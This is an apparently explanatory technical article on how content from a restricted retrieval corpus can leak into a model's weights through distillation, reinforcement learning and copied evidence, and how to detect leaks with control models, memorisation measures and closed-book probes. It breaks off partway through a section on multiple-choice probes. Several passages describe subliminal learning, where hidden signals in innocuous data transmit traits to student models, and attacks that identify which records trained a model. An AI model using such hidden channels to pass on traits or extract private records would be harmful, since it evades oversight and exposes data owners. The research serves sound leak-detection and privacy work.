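# Detecting whether content from a restricted retrieval corpus has leaked into model weights

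## How documents kept for lookup can end up in a model's weights

A restricted retrieval corpus is a set of documents that a language model may search but that its developers do not want stored in the model itself. When someone asks a question, a search tool finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The documents stay in a database, where their owner can edit, lock or delete them.

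Developers have four reasons to keep some documents in a searchable database and out of a model's weights. Privacy is the most obvious, because a search tool can check who is asking before it returns a patient's file, and a model that has memorised the file has no such check. The second is licensing, since a publisher may sell the right to look articles up without the right to train on them. Third, some documents are hazardous, such as laboratory methods for a dangerous pathogen, and a developer can close a database but has no comparable way to recall a model that outsiders have already downloaded. Finally, documents are easier to correct. Editing one takes a minute and changes the next answer, whereas correcting a fact in a trained model takes more training and may leave the old version behind. Some researchers train language models with an external fact database from the start so that the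 facts stay editable.

Much of the research on how documents enter a model's weights comes from researchers who put them there on purpose. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that documents left in the prompt take up space and make every query more expensive, and that models sometimes overlook evidence in them. Experiments like these measure how much document content each training method can put into the weights, which is also useful to developers who want to keep documents out. They probably overstate how much enters by accident, because researchers who inject knowledge on purpose write hundreds of questions about each document.

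### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic keeps a store of 2,000 internal protocols containing about 10,000 checkable facts, such as dose limits, cut-off values and the name of the manager who signs for a controlled drug. One protocol lists 4417 as the extension to ring when the vaccine fridge fails. The clinic has a large model (the teacher) search the store to answer 50,000 typical staff questions, an average of 25 per protocol and five per fact. It then trains a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on those answers. The student is not given the protocols during training, and in service it is supposed to search the store itself. The clinic wants to know whether the student can also produce 4417 with the search tool switched off.

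### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a long calculation whose results depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, because the log-probability of a whole text is then a sum over its tokens:

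$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the text that precedes token $t$.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which in the simplest case is the negative log-probability of text that the developer supplies. If the untrained student gives a probability of 0.001 to "44" after the words "ring extension", its loss at that token is 6.9. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The same adjustments teach both style and content. The clinic may only want its student to pick up a concise style, but a student with no protocol in its prompt can lower its loss on "4417" only by storing the number in its weights.

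### Retrieved text left in the loss

A search agent's trajectory, the full record of one run, contains both text the model wrote and passages the search tool inserted. A developer who computes the training loss over whole trajectories also trains the model on those passages, which amounts to ordinary training on the corpus.

Loss masking closes that route by excluding retrieved text from the training loss. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, taught models to search by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and is adjusted to favour whatever earned it. Their formula multiplies each token's contribution by 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. They apply the same mask to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They used the mask to keep training stable and free of "unintended learning dynamics",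 not to keep the passages secret. With the mask, a Qwen model with seven billion weights gave exactly the reference answer 43.1% of the time, averaged over seven question-answering datasets, against 34.3% without it. These figures don't show how much passage text either model stored, because both models were tested with search switched on and the passages came from Wikipedia, which the base model had almost certainly seen in training.

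Masking removes retrieved tokens from the training targets, but they remain in the input, and everything the model writes after reading them is still a target, including any text it copies. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately trains on such text. It masks the retrieved documents but has the model write out its evidence before answering, and trains on that evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues prompt the model for complete information that "preserves the original wording without modification", and a separate reward favours evidence from which a second, frozen model can work out the right answer. This is sensible with a public encyclopaedia, but with a restricted corpus, a log could show every retrieved token masked even though the model was trained on copies of the same sentences in its own evidence.

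How much harm that does should depend on what is in the prompt during training. In R-Search, the documents are still in the prompt when the model copies from them, so the model already gives the copied tokens a high probability and the update changes the weights little. If a developer later trains a student on such trajectories, removing the documents but keeping the copied evidence as a target, the student can reproduce that evidence only from its weights. This is an inference from how the loss works, and anyone relying on it would want to measure the effect.

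### Answers and reasoning that restate a document

The clinic's setup is harder to handle because its training set contains only questions and answers. There is nothing to mask, but the answer to the fridge question still contains 4417.

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, measured how much a model learns about a document from answers written with that document in the prompt. For each document, they generated 600 to 1,300 questions, had a model answer them with the document in its prompt, and trained a copy of the same model on the answers without the document. They then asked the trained copy about 100 new questions, again without the document. On twenty research papers from the QASPER dataset, a Llama model with eight billion weights scored 0.148 before training on a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 1. After ten passes through the answers, it scored 0.485,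 closing a little over half of the gap to the 0.764 scored by a model with the paper in its prompt.

The clinic's 25 answers per protocol are a small fraction of that amount, and its student model has to learn from 2,000 documents at once, whereas Cho and colleagues trained a separate student for each document. The clinic's leak per document is therefore probably smaller, but these figures are not enough to estimate how much smaller.

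Routine data cleaning may make the exposure worse. Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, trained a very small search agent on only the correct outputs of a larger teacher, which is a sound choice for quality. At the clinic, the same filter would discard answers that get a protocol wrong and keep those that state its facts accurately.

A model's reasoning text can leak as much reference material as its answers. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which describes a way to train models to propose research ideas, warns that a model with a reference text in its prompt may copy from it into its thinking trace, which then becomes training data. Without instructions or structural tags to prevent it, the model copied freely. Reducing the reference to single keywords lowered measured leakage to 0%, but the outputs then passed only about 52% of the quality criteria,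 which made them poor training material. A related problem affects tests of search agents. *Glasseek* (2026) notes that agents can absorb benchmark answers and supporting evidence into their weights during the later stages of training, and can then answer correctly without retrieving anything.

A teacher model can also pass on documents without retrieving them. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to reproduce its own training data exposes its students to that data through its outputs. If a clinic had once trained its teacher on the protocols, switching off the teacher's search tool would do little to keep them out of the student's weights.

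### Context distillation

What the clinic does by hand has a name and an explicit objective. In context distillation, a student without a given text in its prompt learns to match a teacher that has the text in its prompt. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, define an objective for it. Written out token by token, the loss that the student has to minimise is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid c, x_i, y_{i,<t})\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big)$$

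Here $c$ is the document, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the $n$ questions about it, and $y_i$ is the teacher's answer to $x_i$. $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the next token, and only $T$ depends on $c$. Both models start with the same weights, but training changes only the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average over all possible tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. It is zero only when the teacher and student agree exactly. If the teacher gives "44" a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.001, that token adds about 6.5 to the divergence, and the student can close this gap only by learning the number.

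Charakorn and colleagues call this process internalisation, and they count it a success when the model behaves as if $c$ were still in its prompt. For the owner of a restricted corpus, that outcome is a complete leak. They also distinguish training on a single question, which risks overfitting to that question, from training on many questions about one text, which gives the student more general access to the text. The clinic's 50,000 questions look more like the second case.

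Training a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distributions gives it more information than training it on the written answers alone. These probabilities, known as soft labels, include the teacher's second and third choices at every position, and they can leak information that no reader would find in the text. A document's contents can also be stored in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. Charakorn and colleagues trained an auxiliary network that processes a document once and outputs such an adapter. With the adapter in place and the document removed, the model could recall a four-digit number from the middle of filler text with almost perfect accuracy, for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens. Testing the base model without the adapter would not detect this knowledge.

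### On-policy distillation with privileged information

So far the teacher has written the text and the student has imitated it. In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher marks. The teacher may be the same model as the student with one advantage, namely privileged information that the student does not receive. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set out the cycle:

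1. The student receives the question alone and writes an answer token by token.
2. The teacher receives the question together with the privileged information. At every position in the student's answer it calculates how likely each possible next token is. It writes nothing.
3. The loss measures the divergence between the two distributions at each position and averages the results.
4. The update changes the student's weights only. It raises the tokens to which the student gave less probability than the teacher did, and lowers those to which it gave more.

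Suppose the clinic's student guesses "ring extension 20". The teacher, which has the protocol in its context, gives "44" a probability of 0.95 at that position, so the update raises the student's probability of "44". The student has begun to learn the right number although no training text contains it. An auditor who searched the training files for strings from the protocols would find nothing until the student had started to write the number.

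Published results disagree about how much this method carries. Cho and colleagues found that it transferred less than training on the teacher's answers:

| How the student learned (QASPER, word overlap with no document in the prompt) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Context distillation on a fixed set of teacher answers | 0.442 | 0.409 |
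| Plain training on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.373 |
| Cho and colleagues' own hybrid method | 0.558 | 0.442 |
| For comparison: untrained, with the document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.701 |

Talaei and colleagues report the reverse for Wikipedia articles about events after their model's training cutoff. Training on teacher-written text reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the supervised tokens, but on-policy training reached a higher final accuracy.

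The most likely explanation is the direction of the divergence. Talaei and colleagues use forward KL, the form given above. Cho and colleagues' on-policy runs and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) use reverse KL, which swaps teacher and student in the formula and averages with the student's probabilities. Training with reverse KL barely raises the probability of a token that the student considers nearly impossible, however strongly the teacher favours it, and facts specific to a document tend to involve such tokens. Cho and colleagues tested the effects of the divergence and of who writes the training text separately on a set of biomedical articles, scoring ranked lists of answers on a scale up to 1. Student-written text gave 0.324 with reverse KL and 0.450 with forward KL, while teacher-written text with forward KL gave 0.464. Most of the shortfall therefore came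 from the divergence, and little from using student-written text.

How much a student memorizes also depends on the length of the text. In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues had students learn random codes that existed only in the teacher's prompt. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, the teacher's later feedback is only about how to continue from X, so the student learns a code from front to back. Even with forward KL, recall collapsed for students trained on their own text once codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, while recall from teacher-written text stayed near its maximum. An extension number is much shorter than that, but a paragraph may be longer, so on-policy training could plausibly teach a student a protocol's facts but not its wording.

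What the teacher sees also affects how much the student learns. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), students reached 89% strict accuracy on new knowledge when the teacher saw an article plus a worked answer, and 75% when it saw the article alone. A clinic that gives its teacher worked answers along with the protocols should expect more of the content to end up in the student's weights.

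Developers can observe part of this process during training. In Talaei and colleagues' hybrid method, the teacher takes over generating text from the student wherever the two models disagree strongly. On a memo about a fictional company, the teacher generated up to 43% of the tokens early in training but only 1% to 5% at the end, because the student had by then learned the memo's contents. For a restricted corpus, a shrinking gap between teacher and student on questions about the documents is an early warning that the student is learning their contents, and it is easy to log.

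Evidence from ordinary outputs is less informative. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the share of training traces containing privileged material rose for every kind of material tried, and that a penalty reduced it only modestly. Yet when the student worked without the material, leaked words did not become meaningfully more common in its output. This is mildly reassuring about what a student outputs unprompted, but weak evidence about how it would respond to a direct question. Researchers have also begun to build attacks that try to identify which records on-policy distillation used.

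A leak of this kind may make the student somewhat worse at using the store. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled students back the context they had been trained to do without. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 configurations, and the context often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The contexts were system prompts, game hints and general advice on mathematics, so the finding may not extend to documents.

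### Reinforcement learning on document-based answers

Reinforcement learning needs only a verdict on the student's answer, not the teacher's text or probabilities, but a verdict derived from the corpus still conveys information about it. Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If the clinic used its protocols as the reference, a student without documents would find out from each attempt whether its guess was right. It would learn a four-digit extension slowly, because a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and a wrong guess rules out only one number. A few attempts would be enough to learn a yes-or-no rule, such as whether a second nurse must check a dose.

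When the student model can search during training, it can earn the reward by looking up the answer instead of remembering it, and Jin and colleagues saw their models search more as training went on. But an exact-match reward is the same for remembered and retrieved answers, so it doesn't discourage the model from storing facts in its weights.

Written feedback can contain far more information than a score. Robert and Qader describe a variant in which the environment returns written feedback on the student's attempt, such as a program's error message, and a copy of the model that is given this feedback scores the attempt again. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats material given to the teacher before the attempt and feedback given after it as two sources for the same method. If the feedback reads "wrong, the protocol gives 4417", the clinic is doing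 on-policy distillation with the protocol as privileged information, even if it calls the procedure something else.

Some training methods combine a reward with a teacher. Kotoge and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and, for an incorrect one, subtract a penalty that grows with the student's divergence from the teacher. Their teacher and student can both search. If only the teacher could see the documents, the same rule would concentrate its corrections on questions the student cannot answer. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which concerns agents that search in many steps, matching a privileged teacher directly can leak its information and may harm later training. Its proposed method uses the teacher's probabilities only to decide how much each step of a failed search should count. This limits leakage but does not rule it out, because the step values still depend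 on what the teacher saw.

### False alarms and misses

A test for leakage usually produces a score, such as one for each of the clinic's 10,000 facts, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a leak. A false positive is a flagged fact that the student never absorbed, and a false negative is a leaked fact that the test misses. The false-positive rate is the share of clean facts that the test flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of leaked facts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

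Suppose the student has absorbed 200 of the 10,000 facts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flags 98 of the 9,800 clean facts. If its true-positive rate at that setting is 50%, it also flags 100 of the leaked facts and misses the other 100. About half of the clinic's 198 flagged facts are then false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the number of false alarms rises to 980.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a test's performance at all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen leaked fact above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing tests, but it can mislead about how well a test works in a particular use. Of two tests with an AUROC of 0.7, one may catch a fair share of leaks at a false-positive rate of 1% while the other catches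 hardly any. It is therefore useful to also report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The same terms apply to a verdict on a whole model, where a false negative means that the clinic releases a student that can give out the clinic's protocols without a search tool.

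## What counts as a leak

A leak has occurred if the clinic's trained student carries information about the corpus that a control model, trained in the same way but without the corpus, does not. A correct answer is not enough to show this. If the student answers "4417" with its search tool off, the number may be on the clinic's public website, which the student's base model could have read before the clinic trained it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) points out that users can coax a language model into producing almost any string, and that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum. The clinic therefore needs to know what the student would have answered if its training had not involved the protocols.

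### The control model

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wrote this comparison as a formula for a single training document $x$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

$A(S)$ is the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from dataset $S$, and $M$ is the model's score on $x$, which they measured as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The first term averages over models trained on $x$ and the second over models that were not. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not. The difference between the two terms was 0.65 for an old news report in capital letters. It was about 0.04 for stock-option notices written from a template, because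 models trained without one notice were still trained on many others like it.

For a restricted corpus, the control must be trained without any of the documents. If twelve protocols list extension 4417, removing only one would change the student very little, so each protocol would score near zero even if the student could reproduce the number perfectly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that documents with more duplicates had lower scores. This effect suits a study of rare text, but it would mislead the clinic about whether the extension had leaked.

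Morris and colleagues express a similar comparison in bits. Simplified, their estimate of what a model $\hat\theta$ has memorised about $x$, beyond what a reference model $\theta$ could already predict, is

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\} - \log_2 p(x \mid \theta)$$

If the control assigns 4417 a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the student assigns it 0.9, the student has absorbed about 13.1 bits. If the student assigns it only 1 in 100, it has still absorbed 6.6 bits, although it would almost never output the number.

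Comparing the student with its own base model can be misleading, because the two differ in everything that training changed. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher, and varied what the teacher saw. The student gained 3.1 percentage points over the base model when the teacher's prompt included a polished solution, 1.8 when it included no solution, and 1.7 when it included the answer to a different problem. Much of the gain came from the teacher's use of a step-by-step thinking mode that the student did not use during training. The solution itself added at most 1.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference.

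A control for the clinic should therefore start from the same base model and train on the same questions for the same number of steps. Its teacher should also have documents to read, because a teacher with an empty store would refuse or invent answers, and its student would then differ in how it answers as well as in what it knows. The clinic can make a decoy store by copying its protocols and replacing 4417 and the other checkable facts with random alternatives, then train a second student from a teacher that reads the decoy. The clinic should also check the questions, because one that mentions a protocol's dose limit would teach that limit to both students.

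Even a good control gives only an estimate. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats memorisation as the causal effect of training on a document, and nobody can observe how the same model would have behaved without that training. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private data in language models, considers the design that needs the least compute, in which two models train on random halves of the data and each serves as the control for the half it missed. The estimate from one such pair is right on average but noisy, because it depends on how the data was split and on randomness in training. The design also fails for facts that occur in both halves.

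### Five kinds of trace

The comparison can use any measurement, and different measurements pick up different traces of a document.

| Trace | What the clinic's student might do that the control does not |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Continue a protocol's paragraph word for word |
| A fact | Give 4417 as the extension for a failed vaccine fridge |
| The sense in other words | Advise "get a colleague to check it" where the protocol requires verification by a second nurse |
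| Evidence that a record was used | Give slightly higher probabilities to text about the fridge protocol, without being able to answer questions on it |
| Changed behaviour | Ask for the patient's weight before answering any question about a dose |

Exact wording is the easiest trace to define. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) counted a training text as memorised only if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly as its most likely continuation. Their distilled student reproduced 0.07% of a million web texts, against 0.17% for a model of the same size trained on the texts in the ordinary way. A test like this cannot detect 4417, which is only a token or two long. A student can also learn what a document says without seeing its wording. The students that Cho and colleagues trained on question-and-answer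 pairs learned a good deal about research papers without training on the papers. A student that has learned a rule from such answers can state it in words that match neither the document nor the training text.

There can be evidence that a record was used in training even when the model reveals none of its content. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in which only the teacher saw the reference answers. For one mathematics student, the probability of the reference answer barely distinguished training records from others, with an AUROC of 0.516. Another test had the student write fresh text and compared its token probabilities with those of purpose-trained control models. This test averaged an AUROC of 0.875 across fifteen students. But the tester already has both the question and the reference answer, and learns only whether the record was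 in the training set. That may be a serious breach, for instance if the record shows that a named person attended a particular clinic, but it does not mean that someone without the record could recover any of it. Conversely, a student may recite the number 4417 when nobody can establish which of twelve protocols it came from.

Training can change a model's behaviour even when the data never mentions that behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, had a teacher model with a trait such as a fondness for owls write nothing but number sequences. Student models trained on the numbers acquired the trait, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in eight further tasks and trained control students on data from a teacher with a neutral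 prompt. The strength of the effect varied widely. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. Nature Asia, summarising the original paper, notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism unclear. The traits came from a teacher's prompt or earlier training, not from a document store, so the results show only that behaviour can pass to a student without related content in the training data.

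Researchers often use "leak" for just one of these traces. For example, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* counts something as a leak only if it is the teacher's extra material and appears in the student's output.

### Answers that only look like leaks

Comparing the student with the control should cancel out the effects of public knowledge and lucky guesses. If the base model was trained on the clinic's website, the student and the control will both be able to produce 4417. If a protocol says that a second nurse must check a dose, a control that answers "yes" will be right about half the time or more, so a correct answer from the student is weak evidence of a leak. A correct four-digit number is better evidence, because a control would almost never produce it by chance.

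A control model can't help show whether content has leaked into the weights if the model being tested can still retrieve the documents. A deployed assistant may search its document store without showing that it has done so, and it may also reuse cached answers or notes from earlier conversations. The test would then measure what the assistant can look up rather than what its weights contain.

Some methods are designed to test the retrieval database. *WARD* (Jovanović, Staab et al., 2025) describes one for owners who suspect that a company has put their documents into its retrieval store. The owner first watermarks each document by rephrasing it with a language model that slightly favours a secret set of words. The owner then asks the company's system open-ended questions about the documents and pools the replies. If the replies contain more of the favoured words than chance would explain,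 the system has probably been retrieving the documents. The method in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) leaves the originals unchanged and adds invented documents that carry the watermark.

Jovanović and colleagues ran their experiments on articles about fictional people and events, written so that no model could have seen the facts in training. Any knowledge in the replies therefore had to come from the store. The clinic needs to rule out the store instead, because its protocols are there by design and a positive result on the deployed assistant would only confirm that the search tool works. To test the weights, the clinic has to run the student with no search tool, cache or conversation history. It should leave in place any adapter it plans to ship, since an adapter can also hold document content.

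Outsiders who can only chat with the assistant cannot arrange this. An owner who controls the store can still learn something by changing 4417 to 4418 there and asking again. If the assistant keeps answering 4417, the old number is coming from its weights or a stale cache. If it answers 4418, it is reading the store, but the old number may also be in its weights and overridden by the text in its prompt.

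Jovanović and colleagues also tried a much simpler test that asks one question per document, which only a reader of that document should be able to answer. It worked better than the other simple methods when each fact appeared in a single article. When four articles shared the same core facts, it became extremely unreliable, because the system could answer from a different article. Tests of weights have the same weakness, since the student may have learned the extension from a staff newsletter that the clinic was willing to train on. Jovanović and colleagues also found that writing questions from the watermarked text sharply increased false alarms, because the questions carried the watermark.

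### Habits and deductions

Suppose the student never states a protocol but always asks for a patient's weight before discussing a dose, a habit it learned from answers based on the protocols. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the control. It counts if the control is a student whose teacher read nothing, because the documents caused the difference between the two students. That difference would probably disappear if the control's teacher had read another clinic's protocols, because most clinics ask for the weight.

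The second comparison is more useful for most purposes because it isolates what is particular to this corpus. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes such controls as separating problem-specific information from behaviour that comes from giving the teacher extra context. If only this clinic requires a potassium test before a certain drug, and only its student asks for one, the habit reveals the clinic's rule and counts as a leak. The decoy store described above might miss this leak. If the decoy had new phone numbers and dose limits but the same procedures, the control would learn the same habit. A clinic concerned about leaks of both procedures and facts therefore needs both kinds of control.

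Robert and Qader offer a related rule for choosing what to show a teacher: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to memorise it. They are concerned with training quality, but the rule also separates these cases fairly well. A student can work out from a question about a child's dose that weight matters, but it can't work out 4417 from a question about a broken fridge. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that information specific to one problem may not transfer reliably to a student that lacks it in use. This kind of training may therefore leave general habits in a model more often than individual facts, though that is a guess. How much a habit matters depends on why the documents were restricted. A patient loses no privacy when a model asks about weight, but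 a publisher might object to a model that reasons the way the publisher's handbook does.

Some restricted content can be deduced from public information. Suppose a restricted protocol sets a daily maximum of 1,200 mg for a child of 20 kg, and a public leaflet gives the limit as 60 mg per kilogram. A control that has learned the leaflet's limit and can multiply will produce the same figure, so there is no leak. But the control may be a small model that gets the multiplication right only 40% of the time, while the student answers correctly 98% of the time. In that case, the student has stored something from the protocol, even though the figure was never secret.

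Morris and colleagues face this problem with a training example that gives the value of $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number that a capable model should be able to calculate. In their experiments on ordinary text, the reference was a larger model of the same family, trained on much more data. Measured against such a model, the dose figure would hardly count as memorised. A control of the student's own size shows what the protocols added to this student. A stronger reference shows whether outsiders could have worked out the figure anyway, which matters more to a clinic worried about secrecy.

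### Facts that appear in no training text

A student can also acquire a fact when neither the fact nor the question it answers is in its training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) demonstrated this with small networks in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They first trained a teacher to memorise random labels, so there was no pattern to guess from. They then trained a student on some of the teacher's examples, using the teacher's soft labels, here its probabilities for every possible label. Finally, they tested the student on the teacher's other examples, which the student had never seen.

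In the simplest version, the examples were points on a plane, each with one of three random labels, and the student saw 60% of them. A student trained on the plain labels got about 30% of the unseen points right, which is roughly chance. A student trained on soft labels got about 50%. With 20 labels instead of three, the scores were about 6% for plain labels and 66% for soft labels.

In the linear case, a teacher sorts examples into two classes by multiplying 1,600 input numbers by 1,600 weights and adding the results. The total is called a logit, and its sign decides the class. If the student learns the exact logit for one example, it has one equation in 1,600 unknown weights. With 1,600 such examples, it can generally solve for every weight and so match the teacher on every example, including those it was never shown. A linear teacher can memorise nearly two random labels per weight, or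 about 3,100 here. So if the teacher has memorised 2,000 examples and the student learns the logits for 1,600 of them, the student can recover the labels of the other 400. In the experiments, the student's accuracy on unseen examples passed 99% at almost exactly this point. A label gives only the sign of the logit, which leaves many sets of weights possible.

Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, behaved similarly. The task was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training the teacher after it had memorised its examples but before it had discovered the rule. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for enough of those examples answered 100% of the remaining memorised examples correctly. On sums the teacher had never seen, the student did no better than the teacher, so it had acquired the teacher's memorised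 answers without learning the rule.

The effect depends heavily on temperature, the number the developer divides the logits by before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones carry usable information. The perfect score came at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, where nearly all the probability falls on one label, the choice of teacher made no difference. In a setting with 100 labels where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, setting just the smallest entry in each soft label to zero badly damaged recovery.

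A search of the training files for "4417" can already find nothing under on-policy distillation. These experiments make such a search even less reliable, because a student could in principle learn the number from the teacher's probabilities on different questions. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because it works even when the training data is only text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a teacher biased toward dolphins paraphrase ordinary sentences, and strictly filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by about 19 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins and 18 when they contradicted the preference.

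Tracing the effect back to particular training examples is also unreliable. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used methods that estimate how strongly each example pushed the model towards a given behaviour. For one model and a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates were enough to produce the whole effect. The same method worked less well for elephants, and in another model, ranking whole examples barely worked for any preference except dogs. The signal seems to lie in a few tokens scattered across many harmless-looking examples.

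It is uncertain how far the soft-label results carry over to a real language model. In their closest test, Behrens and Zdeborová used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to sort 6,000 random number sequences into 1,000 classes. Students that saw soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the unseen ones, respectively, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. The effect is large, but the test used a teacher and student of identical design, 200 passes through the data, a temperature of 20 and a single label per sequence. Behrens and Zdeborová call their findings a proof of concept and say it is unclear how well they extend to deeper networks.

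Borkar and colleagues found that students memorised much less from their teacher in more realistic distillation. Their teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that an ordinary model of the student's size had not. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities reproduced only 18 of them, even though its training data included those texts. A student trained on text that the teacher wrote reproduced 50. Higher temperatures reduced memorisation in these experiments, the opposite of the toy result. The two findings are compatible because Borkar and colleagues counted only exact 50-token continuations, and a student could absorb many short facts without reproducing a passage of that length.

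The clinic probably also benefits from having a teacher that reads protocols from its prompt. The toy teachers held everything in their weights, so each soft label could carry traces of everything they had memorised. When the clinic's teacher answers a question about hand-washing with only the hand-washing protocol in its prompt, its probabilities should contain nothing about the fridge extension, unless earlier training put that number in its weights. If the search tool returns ten protocols for every question, though, the other nine could also leave faint traces in the probabilities. The student receives these probabilities if the clinic uses on-policy distillation, but not if it trains only on written answers. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that keeping only the teacher's few most likely tokens would block this kind of transfer, but they did not test that in language models.

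## Asking questions with retrieval switched off

The simplest way to look for a leak is to switch off the search tool and ask the student questions whose answers appear only in the documents. Researchers call these closed-book probes. The clinic can run them without inspecting the weights, and people without statistical training can see why a correct "4417" is worrying. Writing a fair set of questions takes more care, because a student that has absorbed nothing from the documents will still get some right.

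### Choosing the facts

Writing careful questions about all 10,000 facts would take too long, so suppose the clinic tests 400. It should draw them at random, because a hand-picked set would over-represent the facts staff found memorable, so nobody could extend the result to the other 9,600.

Someone then has to check that each fact is absent from public text, including the clinic's website, its patient leaflets and the national guidelines its protocols draw on. Searching for the question is safer than searching for the answer, since typing a confidential sentence into a public search engine discloses it. No search covers everything in a base model's training data, so the clinic should also put each question to the base model several times and drop the facts the model repeatedly gets right.

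The clinic should filter questions with the base model, never with the control. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, nothing has leaked, and the clinic drops every question the control answers correctly. About 50 questions would remain. The control would score zero on them because of how they were selected, while the student would still guess about 25 correctly, and all 25 would look like leaks.

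Arbitrary values such as 4417 make the best probes, but facts that contradict common practice are also useful. If national guidance says to discard a vaccine after 30 minutes out of the fridge and the clinic's protocol says 45, a control will usually answer 30. Prior knowledge therefore makes a false alarm less likely, even in a question with only two options.

The clinic should also record how often each fact appeared in the training answers. The student ought to score higher on facts that appeared ten times than on facts that never appeared. If it doesn't, something other than the training answers may explain its score.

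### Free answers, completions and multiple choice

A free-answer question, such as "Which extension do staff ring when the vaccine fridge fails?", tests whether someone can get the fact by asking for it. The clinic taught its student to search, so with the tool off the student may reply that it needs to look the number up. The prompt should ask for a best guess, and the clinic should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

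A completion gives the student the start of a sentence, such as "If the vaccine fridge fails, ring extension", and the clinic checks how the student continues it. This form is closer to ordinary training text and makes a refusal less likely. It can also reveal a fact that the student produces only in a familiar sentence. But if the clinic copies the protocol's own sentence, the student's success may depend on a cue that no user would supply, so the clinic should write some completions in new words.

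Multiple choice measures recognition, which is easier than recall, and it rewards guessing. If a student has absorbed a share $k$ of the facts and guesses at random among $m$ options for the rest, its expected score is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

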